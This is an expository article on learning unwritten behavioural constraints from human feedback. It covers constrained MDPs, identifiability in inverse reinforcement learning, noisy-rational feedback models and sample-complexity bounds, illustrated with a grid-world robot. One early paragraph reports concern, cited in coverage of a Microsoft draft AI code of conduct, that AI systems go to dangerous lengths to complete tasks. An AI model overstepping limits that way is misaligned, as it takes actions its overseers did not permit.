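# How Much Human Feedback Is Needed to Pin Down a Behavioral Constraint

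## The problem: learning a limit that nobody has written down

A behavioural constraint is a limit on what an agent may do while pursuing its goal. For example, a courier's goal is to deliver a parcel, and the speed limit constrains how fast the courier may drive. When engineers can state a limit exactly, they program it in. Often they cannot, so the machine has to learn the limit from people, who can demonstrate behaviour, choose which of two behaviours they prefer, correct the machine, or label what is acceptable. Researchers ask whether a given kind of feedback could ever identify the right constraint, however much of it people supplied, and how much feedback is enough to get close.

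Limits can go unwritten simply because no single value is right in all conditions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a highway. A driver can leave a small gap to the next car in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but needs a larger one at speed, in bad weather and on an emptier road. Experienced drivers adjust the gap without a formula.

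### Goals and limits

A goal ranks outcomes, while a constraint forbids certain behaviour no matter how well it serves the goal. Microsoft made this distinction in a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI models, which it released for public comment on 14 September 2026. Businesses that deploy the models choose the tasks, but neither they nor their users can override the code's red lines, which include a ban on assisting cyberattacks (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). A model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company was responding to concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to complete a task.

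Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, notes that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft code and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft is also incomplete. Somebody has to decide which violations are "meaningful", and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, named other open questions to Reuters, such as how a model should interact with someone in a sensitive state. To settle such questions, a developer with a written code will probably still have to rely on people's judgements of particular cases.

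### A robot on a grid

In a simple example, a robot has to cross a floor divided into a five-by-five grid of cells, from the left end of the middle row to the right end. Each move takes it one cell up, down, left or right. The owner has forbidden the centre cell, perhaps because the floor there is weak, but has told neither the robot nor its programmer.

The straight route crosses the centre and takes four moves. The shortest routes around the centre take six. The learner is given the map and the destination, but not which of the 23 cells besides the start and destination are off limits. If it assumes that exactly one is, there are 23 candidate constraints. If it allows for any combination, there are 2²³, or 8,388,608, minus the combinations that would cut the robot off from its destination.

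### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), a description of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal S$ (the 25 cells), a set of actions $\mathcal A$ (the four moves), the probabilities $p$ with which one state follows another under each action, a reward $r$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states:

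$$M=(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,p,r,\gamma,\mu_0)$$

A policy is a rule for acting. For every state it gives the probability of each action:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\Pr(a_t=a\mid s_t=s)$$

The reward is the number that the agent tries to maximise, summed over time. On the grid, a reward of −1 for every move until the robot arrives makes short routes better than long ones. The discount factor shrinks whatever lies further off: with $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value. The worth of a policy is its expected discounted total, where $\mathbb E_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy:

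$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The cost is a second number, and the constraint limits its total. On the grid the cost $c$ is 1 for a move into the centre cell and 0 for any other move. The total has the same form as before:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

A constrained MDP asks for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget $b$:

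$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b$$

With $b=0$ the constraint is hard, and the policy must incur no cost. With $b$ above zero it is soft. Without discounting, a budget of 0.1 lets the robot cross the centre once every ten runs on average. Liu and colleagues point out that because the budget applies to an average, a soft constraint tolerates a very costly event if it is improbable enough. A cost of 100 that occurs once in a thousand runs uses the same budget as a cost of 1 that occurs once in ten. An owner who means "never" therefore wants a different budget from one who means "seldom", even if both object to the robot entering the same cell.

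Some limits, such as "do not pass the same door twice", depend on the whole route and cannot be broken down into a cost for each step. For these, Liu and colleagues define the cost on the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. A trajectory cost can express more than a sum of per-step costs, but it generally leaves the learner with more to find out.

The cost is kept separate from the reward because the right penalty for bad conduct depends on the task. Under suitable conditions, the constrained problem for a single task becomes an ordinary one in which the agent maximises $r-\lambda c$, for the right penalty $\lambda$. With a reward of −1 per move and no discounting, going round the centre takes the robot two extra moves, so any penalty above 2 keeps it off the forbidden cell. If boxes block the cells directly above and below the centre, the shortest way round takes eight moves.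 A penalty of 3, which was enough before, now sends the robot straight across, because four moves plus the penalty come to 7. The hard constraint holds in both rooms, but a learner that has learned only a penalty may carry the wrong one into the next room.

### What people can supply

A demonstration is a run that a person performs. The owner steers the robot from left to right, and the learner records each move. Inferring a constraint from these records when the goal is known is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Demonstrations require a person who can operate the robot, and Liu and colleagues describe learning from human interventions as a way around that requirement. The person lets the robot drive and steps in when something looks wrong. If the person pushes the robot towards the upper rows as it nears the centre, the push is a directional correction. The learner learns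 from it which way the behaviour should change, but not by how much.

In a comparison, a person looks at two routes and picks the better one. This is quick and needs no skill at steering, but the person has to pick one even when both routes run over the weak floor. An absolute safety label avoids this problem because the person looks at a single route and says whether it respects the limit.

All four kinds of feedback come from people who make mistakes, so a learner needs some model of how mistakes happen. The usual choice is the softmax model of a noisily rational human. People mostly choose the option with the higher reward, and they slip more often when the options are close. If the options have rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

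$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta r_j}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta=0$ the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1.

The formula has a rationale beyond convenience. Suppose a person sets the choice probabilities $p_i$ so as to maximise the expected reward plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

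$$\sum_i p_i r_i-\frac1\beta\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so $r_i-\tfrac1\beta\log p_i$ must be the same for every option. Solving for $p_i$ gives a constant times $e^{\beta r_i}$, which is the softmax. Liu and colleagues build their survey on an objective of this form, extended to whole sequences of actions, partly because it can represent the bounded rationality of human demonstrators. The formula is still an assumption about people, and it does not describe the errors of someone who misreads the map or is wrong about which cell is weak.

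With two options the softmax reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If route A is worth one unit more than route B and $\beta=1$, a person chooses A about 73% of the time. The person therefore chooses B more than a quarter of the time, despite having a definite preference for A, and even when the model of the person is exactly right.

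### When more data helps

Asking the same question many times averages out this kind of noise, and the share of answers favouring A settles near 73%. Other gaps in a learner's knowledge remain however many questions it asks. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different patterns of feedback in the long run. If two constraints would lead a person to give the same feedback with the same frequencies, no amount of that feedback can tell them apart. The constraints that fit unlimited feedback equally well form the feasible set, and more feedback can't narrow the candidates any further than that.

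Some of the ambiguity that remains in the feasible set is harmless. If the cost of every action and the budget both double, the same policies stay within the limit, so the learner cannot recover the scale of the cost and does not need to. Other ambiguities matter a good deal. Suppose a commuter never takes a toll bridge, either because their employer forbids it or because they dislike the toll. Another thousand mornings of observation will not separate the two explanations as long as the toll and the alternatives stay the same, yet they lead to opposite predictions for the day the toll is lifted. Liu and colleagues note that, in general, different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known. Feedback from a different situation, or of a different kind,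 such as asking the commuter, can sometimes provide the evidence to resolve it.

Sample complexity is the other matter: how many samples are enough for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take an owner who wants to know how often a fixed policy breaks the rule. The owner watches runs at random, labels each one yes or no, and wants the observed share to fall within five percentage points of the true one, with 95% probability. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, guarantees this once the number of labels $n$ satisfies

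$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

which comes to 738. Halving the permitted error to 2.5 points raises the number to 2,952. Halving the permitted chance of failure instead raises it only to 877. Many results on learning from feedback share this pattern, in which precision is expensive and confidence is comparatively cheap.

The figure of 738 is an upper bound because plain averaging succeeds with that many labels. It can succeed with fewer, and the usual normal approximation puts the number near 385. A lower bound applies to every possible method. Anyone who can estimate the share to better than five points can also distinguish a policy that breaks the rule in 45% of runs from one that breaks it in 55%. By a standard inequality from information theory, no procedure can do that with 95% reliability in both cases from fewer than 81 labels. The true requirement therefore lies between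 81 and 738. Both bounds grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so researchers regard the problem as settled up to a constant factor, but that factor is about nine here, which makes a large difference to the person doing the labelling.

Lower bounds usually describe the worst case, so a particular problem may need less data than the bound. Upper bounds in research papers often omit the constant. If a bound grows like $SA/\varepsilon^2$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, an engineer can infer that four times as many states call for four times as much data, but cannot calculate how much to collect without the constant.

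### What the numbers count

The word "sample" means different things in different bounds. In some, a sample is an expert action, one choice within a demonstration, so a six-move trip across the grid supplies six samples even though the owner gave only one demonstration. In others, it is an environment step, a move the machine makes while it explores, often in a simulator with nobody watching. In still others, it is a human query, one judgement by one person.

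The same study can look small or large depending on whether we count queries or environment steps. Suppose each of the 738 runs lasts 200 steps and the owner labels each run once. The owner answers 738 queries, and the robot takes 147,600 environment steps. At 30 seconds a label, the queries take the owner about six hours, while a fast simulator might produce the steps in less than a minute. If three people label every run, the number of queries rises to 2,214 but the number of steps doesn't change.

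Comparing bounds stated in different units can therefore rank two methods in the wrong practical order. A method that needs 500,000 simulated steps and 200 human answers is usually more practical than one that needs 5,000 of each, even though it takes a hundred times as many steps. If a physical robot has to take those steps, and can wear out or fall through a weak floor, the second method may be the better choice. Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems when human judgement is scarce or hard to give, concentrates on human queries because computing gets cheaper and people's time does not.

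## What demonstrations reveal about a person's goal

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint when the goal is already known. Much of the theory of what demonstrations can determine comes from an older field, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the goal itself. The basic difficulty is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, as Stuart Russell noted in 1998 and he and Andrew Ng worked out two years later. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour. If the robot on the grid receives 0 for every move, all routes are equally good, including the one its owner demonstrated.

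For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell gave an exact test. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from each state to each other state, let $P_\pi$ be the same table for the demonstrated policy $\pi$, and let $R$ list the reward of every state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the total discounted reward from each state for a person who keeps following $\pi$. The inequality therefore requires that following $\pi$ now is at least as good as trying $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$. A region of reward functions, rather than a single one, satisfies this inequality.

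*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into representational and experimental parts. Representational ambiguity is like a choice of units, since doubling every reward or adding 5 to each changes no decision in any environment. Experiments also can't rule out a constant reward, because it is consistent with any behaviour. Experimental ambiguity arises when different rewards would produce the same behaviour in the environment observed. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to cell $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps cell $y$ is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles for $y$ once $x$ is 11 or more steps away and $y$ is at most 4, then $y$ is rewarding, and the experimenter can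 use the distances to estimate roughly how its reward compares with that of $x$.

An experimenter who could freely change the environment would need few experiments to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, testing many pairs of states at once, until only the best and the worst state remain. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble between the best and the worst. A binary search over the odds finds where each state's reward lies between those two. The number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy. For 25 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the method takes about 17 environments, although the experimenter has to see the agent's choice in every state of each one. Real experimenters have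 less freedom. In simulated ten-by-ten mazes where only the walls could move, the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for some cell, when the largest reward was 10.

### What a person's slips give away

An expert who never slips shows which action is best but not by how much. Someone who slips in the way the softmax describes shows more, because costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much more. Their expert maximises reward plus $1/\beta$ times entropy over the whole future. If the learner knows $\beta$, the discount factor and the expert's policy $\pi$, the rewards that fit are those of the form

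$$r(s,a)=\tfrac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. The policy fixes the logarithm and leaves $v$ entirely open. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. The five-by-five grid has 25 states and four moves, so 100 rewards. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, 75 in all, which leaves 25 numbers free.

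Adding a term $h(s)-\gamma h(s')$ to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ is called potential shaping. It leaves behaviour alone because the additions cancel along any route, apart from the first:

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big[h(s_t)-\gamma h(s_{t+1})\big]=h(s_0)$$

All routes from the same starting point gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was.

Two rooms are enough to show what this can hide. A person can stay in a room or go through the door to the other one, and $\gamma=0.5$. Under what we can call the presence reward, the person earns 1 for each step spent staying in the right-hand room. Shaping with $h=0$ on the left and $h=-2$ on the right turns this into an arrival reward:

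| Room | Action | Presence reward | Added by shaping | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | Go through the door | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Right | Stay | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Right | Go through the door | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The presence reward describes a person who likes being in the right-hand room, and the arrival reward describes a person who likes entering it and hates leaving. With $\beta=1$, both people go through the door from the left 59% of the time and stay on the right 79% of the time, so no number of demonstrations in these rooms will distinguish the two rewards. They lead to different behavior if the door is locked and trying to go through it from the left achieves nothing. A robot with the arrival reward will keep pushing on the door because it earns 1 for every push, while a robot with the presence reward has no reason to push.

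### Watching the same person elsewhere

A learner can distinguish the two rewards by observing the person under different conditions, as the locked door shows. Cao and colleagues proved that observing someone act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. With the locked door, a person with the presence reward pushes half the time, and a person with the arrival reward pushes 73% of the time. Changing only the discount factor also distinguishes them. At $\gamma=0.9$, the person goes through the unlocked door 67% of the time under the presence reward and 42% under the arrival reward, so a few dozen choices would usually be enough to tell which reward the person has. A learner can't set someone's patience directly, but raising the chance that the task will be cut short has the same effect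 as lowering the discount factor.

How different is sufficiently different? Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check. Let $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ be the transition tables for action $a$ in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

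$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_A} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_A}\end{pmatrix}=2S-1$$

Demonstrations in two environments fail to rule out a false reward only if it differs from the true one by potential shaping in both. The matrix's $2S$ columns correspond to the two sets of potentials, which must produce the same change in reward. A rank of $2S-1$ means that they do so only when that change is a constant. For the two rooms, the matrix has four columns and rank 3, whether the experimenter locks the door or changes the discount factor.

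Some rewards fail the test no matter how many experts the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that no one's actions affect. A bonus for rainy days changes no choice in any environment, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. This is harmless unless the learned reward is given to an agent that can affect the variable, such as a trader large enough to move the price. In practice, two environments may also pass the test but be nearly alike, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can then become large errors in the reward.

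With finite data, the learner needs a method for combining the experts' demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one with a guarantee on the number of demonstrations. The method looks for the single reward under which all the experts, each in a different environment, come closest to optimal. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. The learner first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is roughly right, then picks the one in which behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

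After $n$ rounds, the loss from acting on the learned reward in the worst of these environments falls roughly as $1/n$, so halving it takes about twice as many demonstrations rather than the usual four times. The loss falls faster than the error in the reward, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, because near the optimum the loss grows with the square of that error. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although having more of them lengthens the warm-up. In experiments, Villin and colleagues needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. An expert who is noisier than assumed adds an error that more data will not remove.

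### When a limit hides the goal

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what changes when the person also obeys a limit that the learner knows. Their smallest example has one state and two actions. It could describe a driver who gains 2 units more from the fast road than from the slow one, under a rule that allows the fast road on at most three-quarters of trips. With $\beta=1$ and no rule, the driver would take the fast road 88% of the time. With the rule, the driver takes it exactly 75% of the time, and would do the same for any advantage of about 1.1 or more. The demonstrations therefore show only that the advantage is at least about 1.1. A learner that ignores the rule infers an advantage of about 1.1 and wrongly predicts that the driver will stay at 75% if the rule is lifted.

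Identification up to potential shaping also depends on the entropy term, which gives every action some probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a penalty on the squared probabilities, and their expert then always takes the better action. Any advantage of 1 or more for that action explains the behaviour equally well. How much a demonstration reveals therefore depends on a fine detail of the assumed model of the person, which is a concern because nobody observes that detail directly.

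They also prove that demonstrations must determine the reward up to a constant if the learner is to behave correctly under every small change to the transition probabilities and every budget. Determining the reward only up to potential shaping is not enough. Demonstrations from a single environment with two or more states therefore never suffice, unless the learner can restrict the form of the reward in advance, for example to a few known features.

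Doing well in the original environment is a more modest aim, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an explicit number of demonstrations for it:

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{32R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $R$ is the largest size of any feature. With ten features, $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 19,173 demonstrations, each of 42 steps if $\gamma=0.9$. The bound does not depend on the number of states. But the demonstrations guarantee near-expert performance only under the same transitions and the same limit.

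### Which ambiguities matter

A learner that will act only in the environment where it observed demonstrations can tolerate ambiguity about the reward that would make it fail in a new environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by grouping all the rewards that would produce the same data. One source of data is no more ambiguous than another if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's. A source is good enough for a particular use if all the rewards within each group lead to the same result in that use.

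In this ordering, demonstrations by a noisily rational expert are less ambiguous than demonstrations by a perfect one, and noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour are less ambiguous still. Noisy comparisons are also less ambiguous than noiseless ones, because how often the judge errs shows how far apart two options are, while a perfect judge gives only their order. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Some sources can't be ranked against each other because each rules out rewards that the other allows, so combining them always narrows the set of possible rewards. Most sources, even demonstrations by a perfect expert, are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because when outcomes depend on chance, an agent has to know how much better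 one outcome is than another.

Transfer fails more badly if the reward can depend on where a move ends. Suppose a move on a slippery floor ends half the time in a puddle and half the time on the carpet. The demonstrations give information only about the average of the two rewards. If the floor dries and the move always ends on the carpet, the learner can't tell what the reward will be. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the data could give any expected reward.

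### Estimating every goal that fits

Older algorithms dealt with the ambiguity by picking one reward, such as the one that makes the expert's choices look most clearly right. In 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli and co-authors estimated the whole feasible set of rewards, and others have since done the same for cost functions. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the 2021 work was the first to analyze how many samples are needed to estimate the set when the learner can query the environment, although Ng and Russell's inequalities had already defined the set implicitly.

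To say how good an estimate is, one needs a distance between sets. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Hausdorff distance. For each reward in the true set $\mathcal R$, find the closest one in the estimated set $\hat{\mathcal R}$, and note the largest gap. Then do the same in the other direction, and keep the larger result:

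$$\mathcal H(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\|r-\hat r\|_\infty,\ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\|r-\hat r\|_\infty\Big\}$$

The gap between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and time step. If the true set for a single action runs from 0 to 0.5 and the estimate runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the distance between the sets is 0.4, because 0.9 is 0.4 away from the nearest true reward. The distance is measured both from the true set to the estimate and from the estimate to the true set. Otherwise a learner could do well by naming one correct reward or by including every possible reward.

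For episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between −1 and 1, Metelli and colleagues proved that in the worst case any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

If the transition probabilities don't change over time, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$. Sampling every state, action and time step equally often achieves the same order, up to logarithmic factors. The 2021 analysis had no extra term in $S$, because it compared one chosen reward from each set. The Hausdorff distance depends on the worst-case reward in the set, so the learner must estimate every transition probability well.

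The bounds agree much less closely in actual numbers. For 25 states, four actions, 12 steps, unchanging transitions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.03$, the constants in the theorems give a lower bound of about 19,000 samples and an upper bound of about 3.5 billion. Very little of this sampling requires human effort. The main theorems assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so every sample goes into learning how the environment responds. Even when the policy is unknown, the learner only needs to find out which actions the expert ever takes, not how often. An expert who always makes the same choice in a given state and time step would have to show it once for each combination, or 300 times in all.

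Restricting the form of the reward is the standard way to reduce ambiguity, but it can make the estimate sensitive to small errors. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which the reward depends only on the state, and the expert's action leads to either of two states with probability close to one half. If the estimated probability falls just on the wrong side of one half, the learner concludes that the expert prefers the wrong state, and the distance between the true and estimated sets of feasible rewards jumps to at least 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that the feasible set is also statistically harder to estimate when some of the data come from weaker experts.

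After estimating the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations, most algorithms pick one and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. If the task is to output a reward, the best choice by this standard may lie outside the set.

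In their illustration, a learner must use six pieces of feedback from a simulated person, Alice, about the objects on a road to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The rewards that fit her feedback give values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the robust answer is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback does not even establish which direction Alice prefers, and a learner that relied on a single reward would not detect this.

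## Inferring a constraint from demonstrations when the goal is known

If a capable expert passes up an action that would have earned more reward, a learner that already knows the goal can infer that something must forbid the action. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which the quickest way to the goal crosses a bridge. An agent that knows only the reward takes the bridge, and a lion eats the agent. An agent that has watched an expert take a longer way round can infer that the bridge is off limits, without knowing why.

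As with the commuter who avoids the toll bridge, the inference depends on the learner having the right reward. It also depends on the expert being good at the task, because someone who has never noticed the quick way across produces the same demonstrations as someone who avoids it because they know about the lion.

### What one detour proves

The owner of the robot on the five-by-five grid steers it right, up, right, right, down and right, which takes it around the centre in six moves. The learner is given a penalty of 1 for each move, so it can work out that the four-move straight route would have been better. The centre is the only cell on the straight route that the owner avoided, so it must be off limits.

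The run also shows that seven cells are allowed, since an owner who obeys the limit would not have driven through a forbidden one. With those seven and the centre settled, 17 of the 25 cells remain undetermined. Any combination of them could be forbidden too, and the owner's route would still be the best available. The run is therefore consistent with $2^{17}$, or 131,072, different hard constraints.

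The demonstration would have been less informative if the robot had taken a different six-move route, going up first, along the whole second row and down at the end. The learner would then know only that at least one of the three cells between start and destination is forbidden, which leaves $7\times2^{15}$, or 229,376, possible constraints.

More runs help up to a point. Eight six-move routes avoid the centre, four above it and four below, and together they pass through every other cell except the ten in the top and bottom rows. An owner who always takes a shortest permitted route never enters those two rows, so the learner can't tell which of the ten cells are forbidden, and 1,024 constraints fit however many runs it sees. Demonstrations reveal a limit only where crossing it would earn the expert more reward. If the floor of the top row were as weak as the centre, no number of perfect demonstrations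 of this task would reveal it.

### Sorting actions into three cases

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a test for cost functions, much as Ng and Russell had done for rewards. The test uses the reward advantage of an action $a$ in a state $s$:

$$A^r(s,a)=Q^r(s,a)-V^r(s)$$

Here $Q^r(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking $a$ now and following the expert afterwards, and $V^r(s)$ is the total for following the expert from the start. $Q^c$ and $V^c$ are the same totals for cost. A cost function belongs to the feasible cost set if it meets the right condition for every action in every state:

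| Case | Does the expert take the action? | Reward advantage | Condition on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | Yes | Any | $Q^c=V^c$ |
| Constraint-violating | No | Above zero | $Q^c>V^c$ |
| Non-critical | No | Zero or below | $Q^c\le V^c$ |

Under a hard constraint, the expert incurs no cost, so $V^c$ is zero. Expert-consistent actions then incur zero cost, and actions that violate the constraint lead to a positive cost, whose size doesn't matter.

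The condition on non-critical actions is a convention. Yue, Li and Liu note in their proof that the expert's behaviour would remain optimal whatever these actions cost. Under a hard constraint, they set the cost to zero because they want the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the expert's behaviour. If costs attach to cells, this convention reduces the 131,072 constraints on the grid to one, which forbids only the centre. The demonstration itself gives no reason to prefer that constraint to the others.

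The result also depends on whether the learner assigns costs to moves or to cells. From the cell to the left of the centre, the owner takes five more moves, while going straight across would take three, so the move into the centre has an advantage of 2 and counts as a violation. From the cell above the centre, the owner takes three more moves, and going down into the centre and then turning right would also take three. The advantage is zero, so a learner that assigns costs to moves concludes that the robot may enter the weak centre cell from above. A learner that assigns costs to cells avoids this mistake.

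According to the 2024 text of the paper, a route that ties with the expert's on reward but departs from the expert's path must break the constraint. On the grid, this would mean that the mirror-image route below the centre breaks it. Yue, Li and Liu corrected this in their poster for the 2025 publication, writing that such a route may or may not break the constraint.

Under a soft constraint, an expert who passes up extra reward must already have an expected cost equal to the budget. Otherwise, the expert could take the better action occasionally and still stay within the limit. For soft constraints, the test also requires an expert who never randomises. For example, the driver who takes the fast road on exactly three-quarters of trips uses both roads, so the test would assign both the same cost, although only the fast road uses up the allowance.

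### The smallest explanation

The preference for few constraints goes back to Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner starts with a model of the environment and a reward, takes both to be correct, and looks for the prohibitions that best explain the demonstrations. It assumes a noisily rational expert who chooses among permitted routes. In an environment without chance, and with $R(\tau)$ as the total reward of route $\tau$, the probability of a permitted route under a set of prohibitions $C$ is

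$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z_C},\qquad Z_C=\sum_{\tau'\ \text{permitted by}\ C}e^{\beta R(\tau')}$$

Forbidding a cell that the expert never entered removes terms from $Z_C$, which makes every demonstrated route more probable. Maximizing likelihood alone would therefore forbid everything the expert did not do, so the learner needs a rule for when to stop. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time, always the one that raises the likelihood most. This greedy method is fast, but it may miss a combination of constraints that fits the data better.

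The grid shows roughly how many demonstrations such a learner needs. Suppose the owner considers only routes of up to six moves. With $\beta=1$ and no prohibition, the owner would avoid the centre on about 21% of trips, so a single detour is weak evidence of a prohibition. Three detours in a row would have a probability below 1%. If the owner were more reliable, with $\beta=3$, a single detour would have a probability of only 1.8%. When the learner knows the map and the reward, a handful of demonstrations can therefore be enough to identify a prohibition on something the reward strongly favours.

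The same calculation can lead us to infer a rule from a habit. Under the model, half of the shortest trips should pass below the centre once it is off limits. If the owner always passes above it out of habit, the probability of ten such trips is 1 in 1,024, and forbidding the cell just below the centre makes those trips 1,024 times as likely. The three-case test avoids this error because the lower route earns no more than the upper one.

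The noise also helps the learner. If the owner really chose among all routes in this way, they would occasionally enter the top row, so unlimited demonstrations would reveal every forbidden cell that the robot could otherwise reach. As with inferring rewards, an assumption about how people make mistakes lets the learner identify more of the answer.

Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. According to Liu and colleagues, the algorithm works only in environments with a limited number of distinct states and no randomness, while later methods also handle continuous movement and random outcomes.

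### Three levels of optimisation, or two

Checking every combination of prohibitions is impossible in a large environment, so most methods adjust a cost function step by step. The standard form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) has three nested problems:

$$\max_c\ \max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_\pi\ \big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big]$$

The innermost problem finds the policy $\pi$ that does best under a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The middle one raises $\lambda$ until the policy respects the limit. The outermost one changes the cost $c$ so that the expert's policy $\pi_E$ does as well as possible relative to the learner's.

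On the grid, the learner's first policy drives straight across the centre and scores −4 against the owner's −6. The outer problem then puts a cost on the centre, because the learner enters it and the owner doesn't. The middle problem raises the penalty for crossing it to more than 2. The inner problem then finds a new best route of six moves, which closes the gap between the scores. In larger problems the three searches interfere with one another, because a poor policy gives misleading evidence about the penalty, and a poor penalty gives misleading evidence about the cost.

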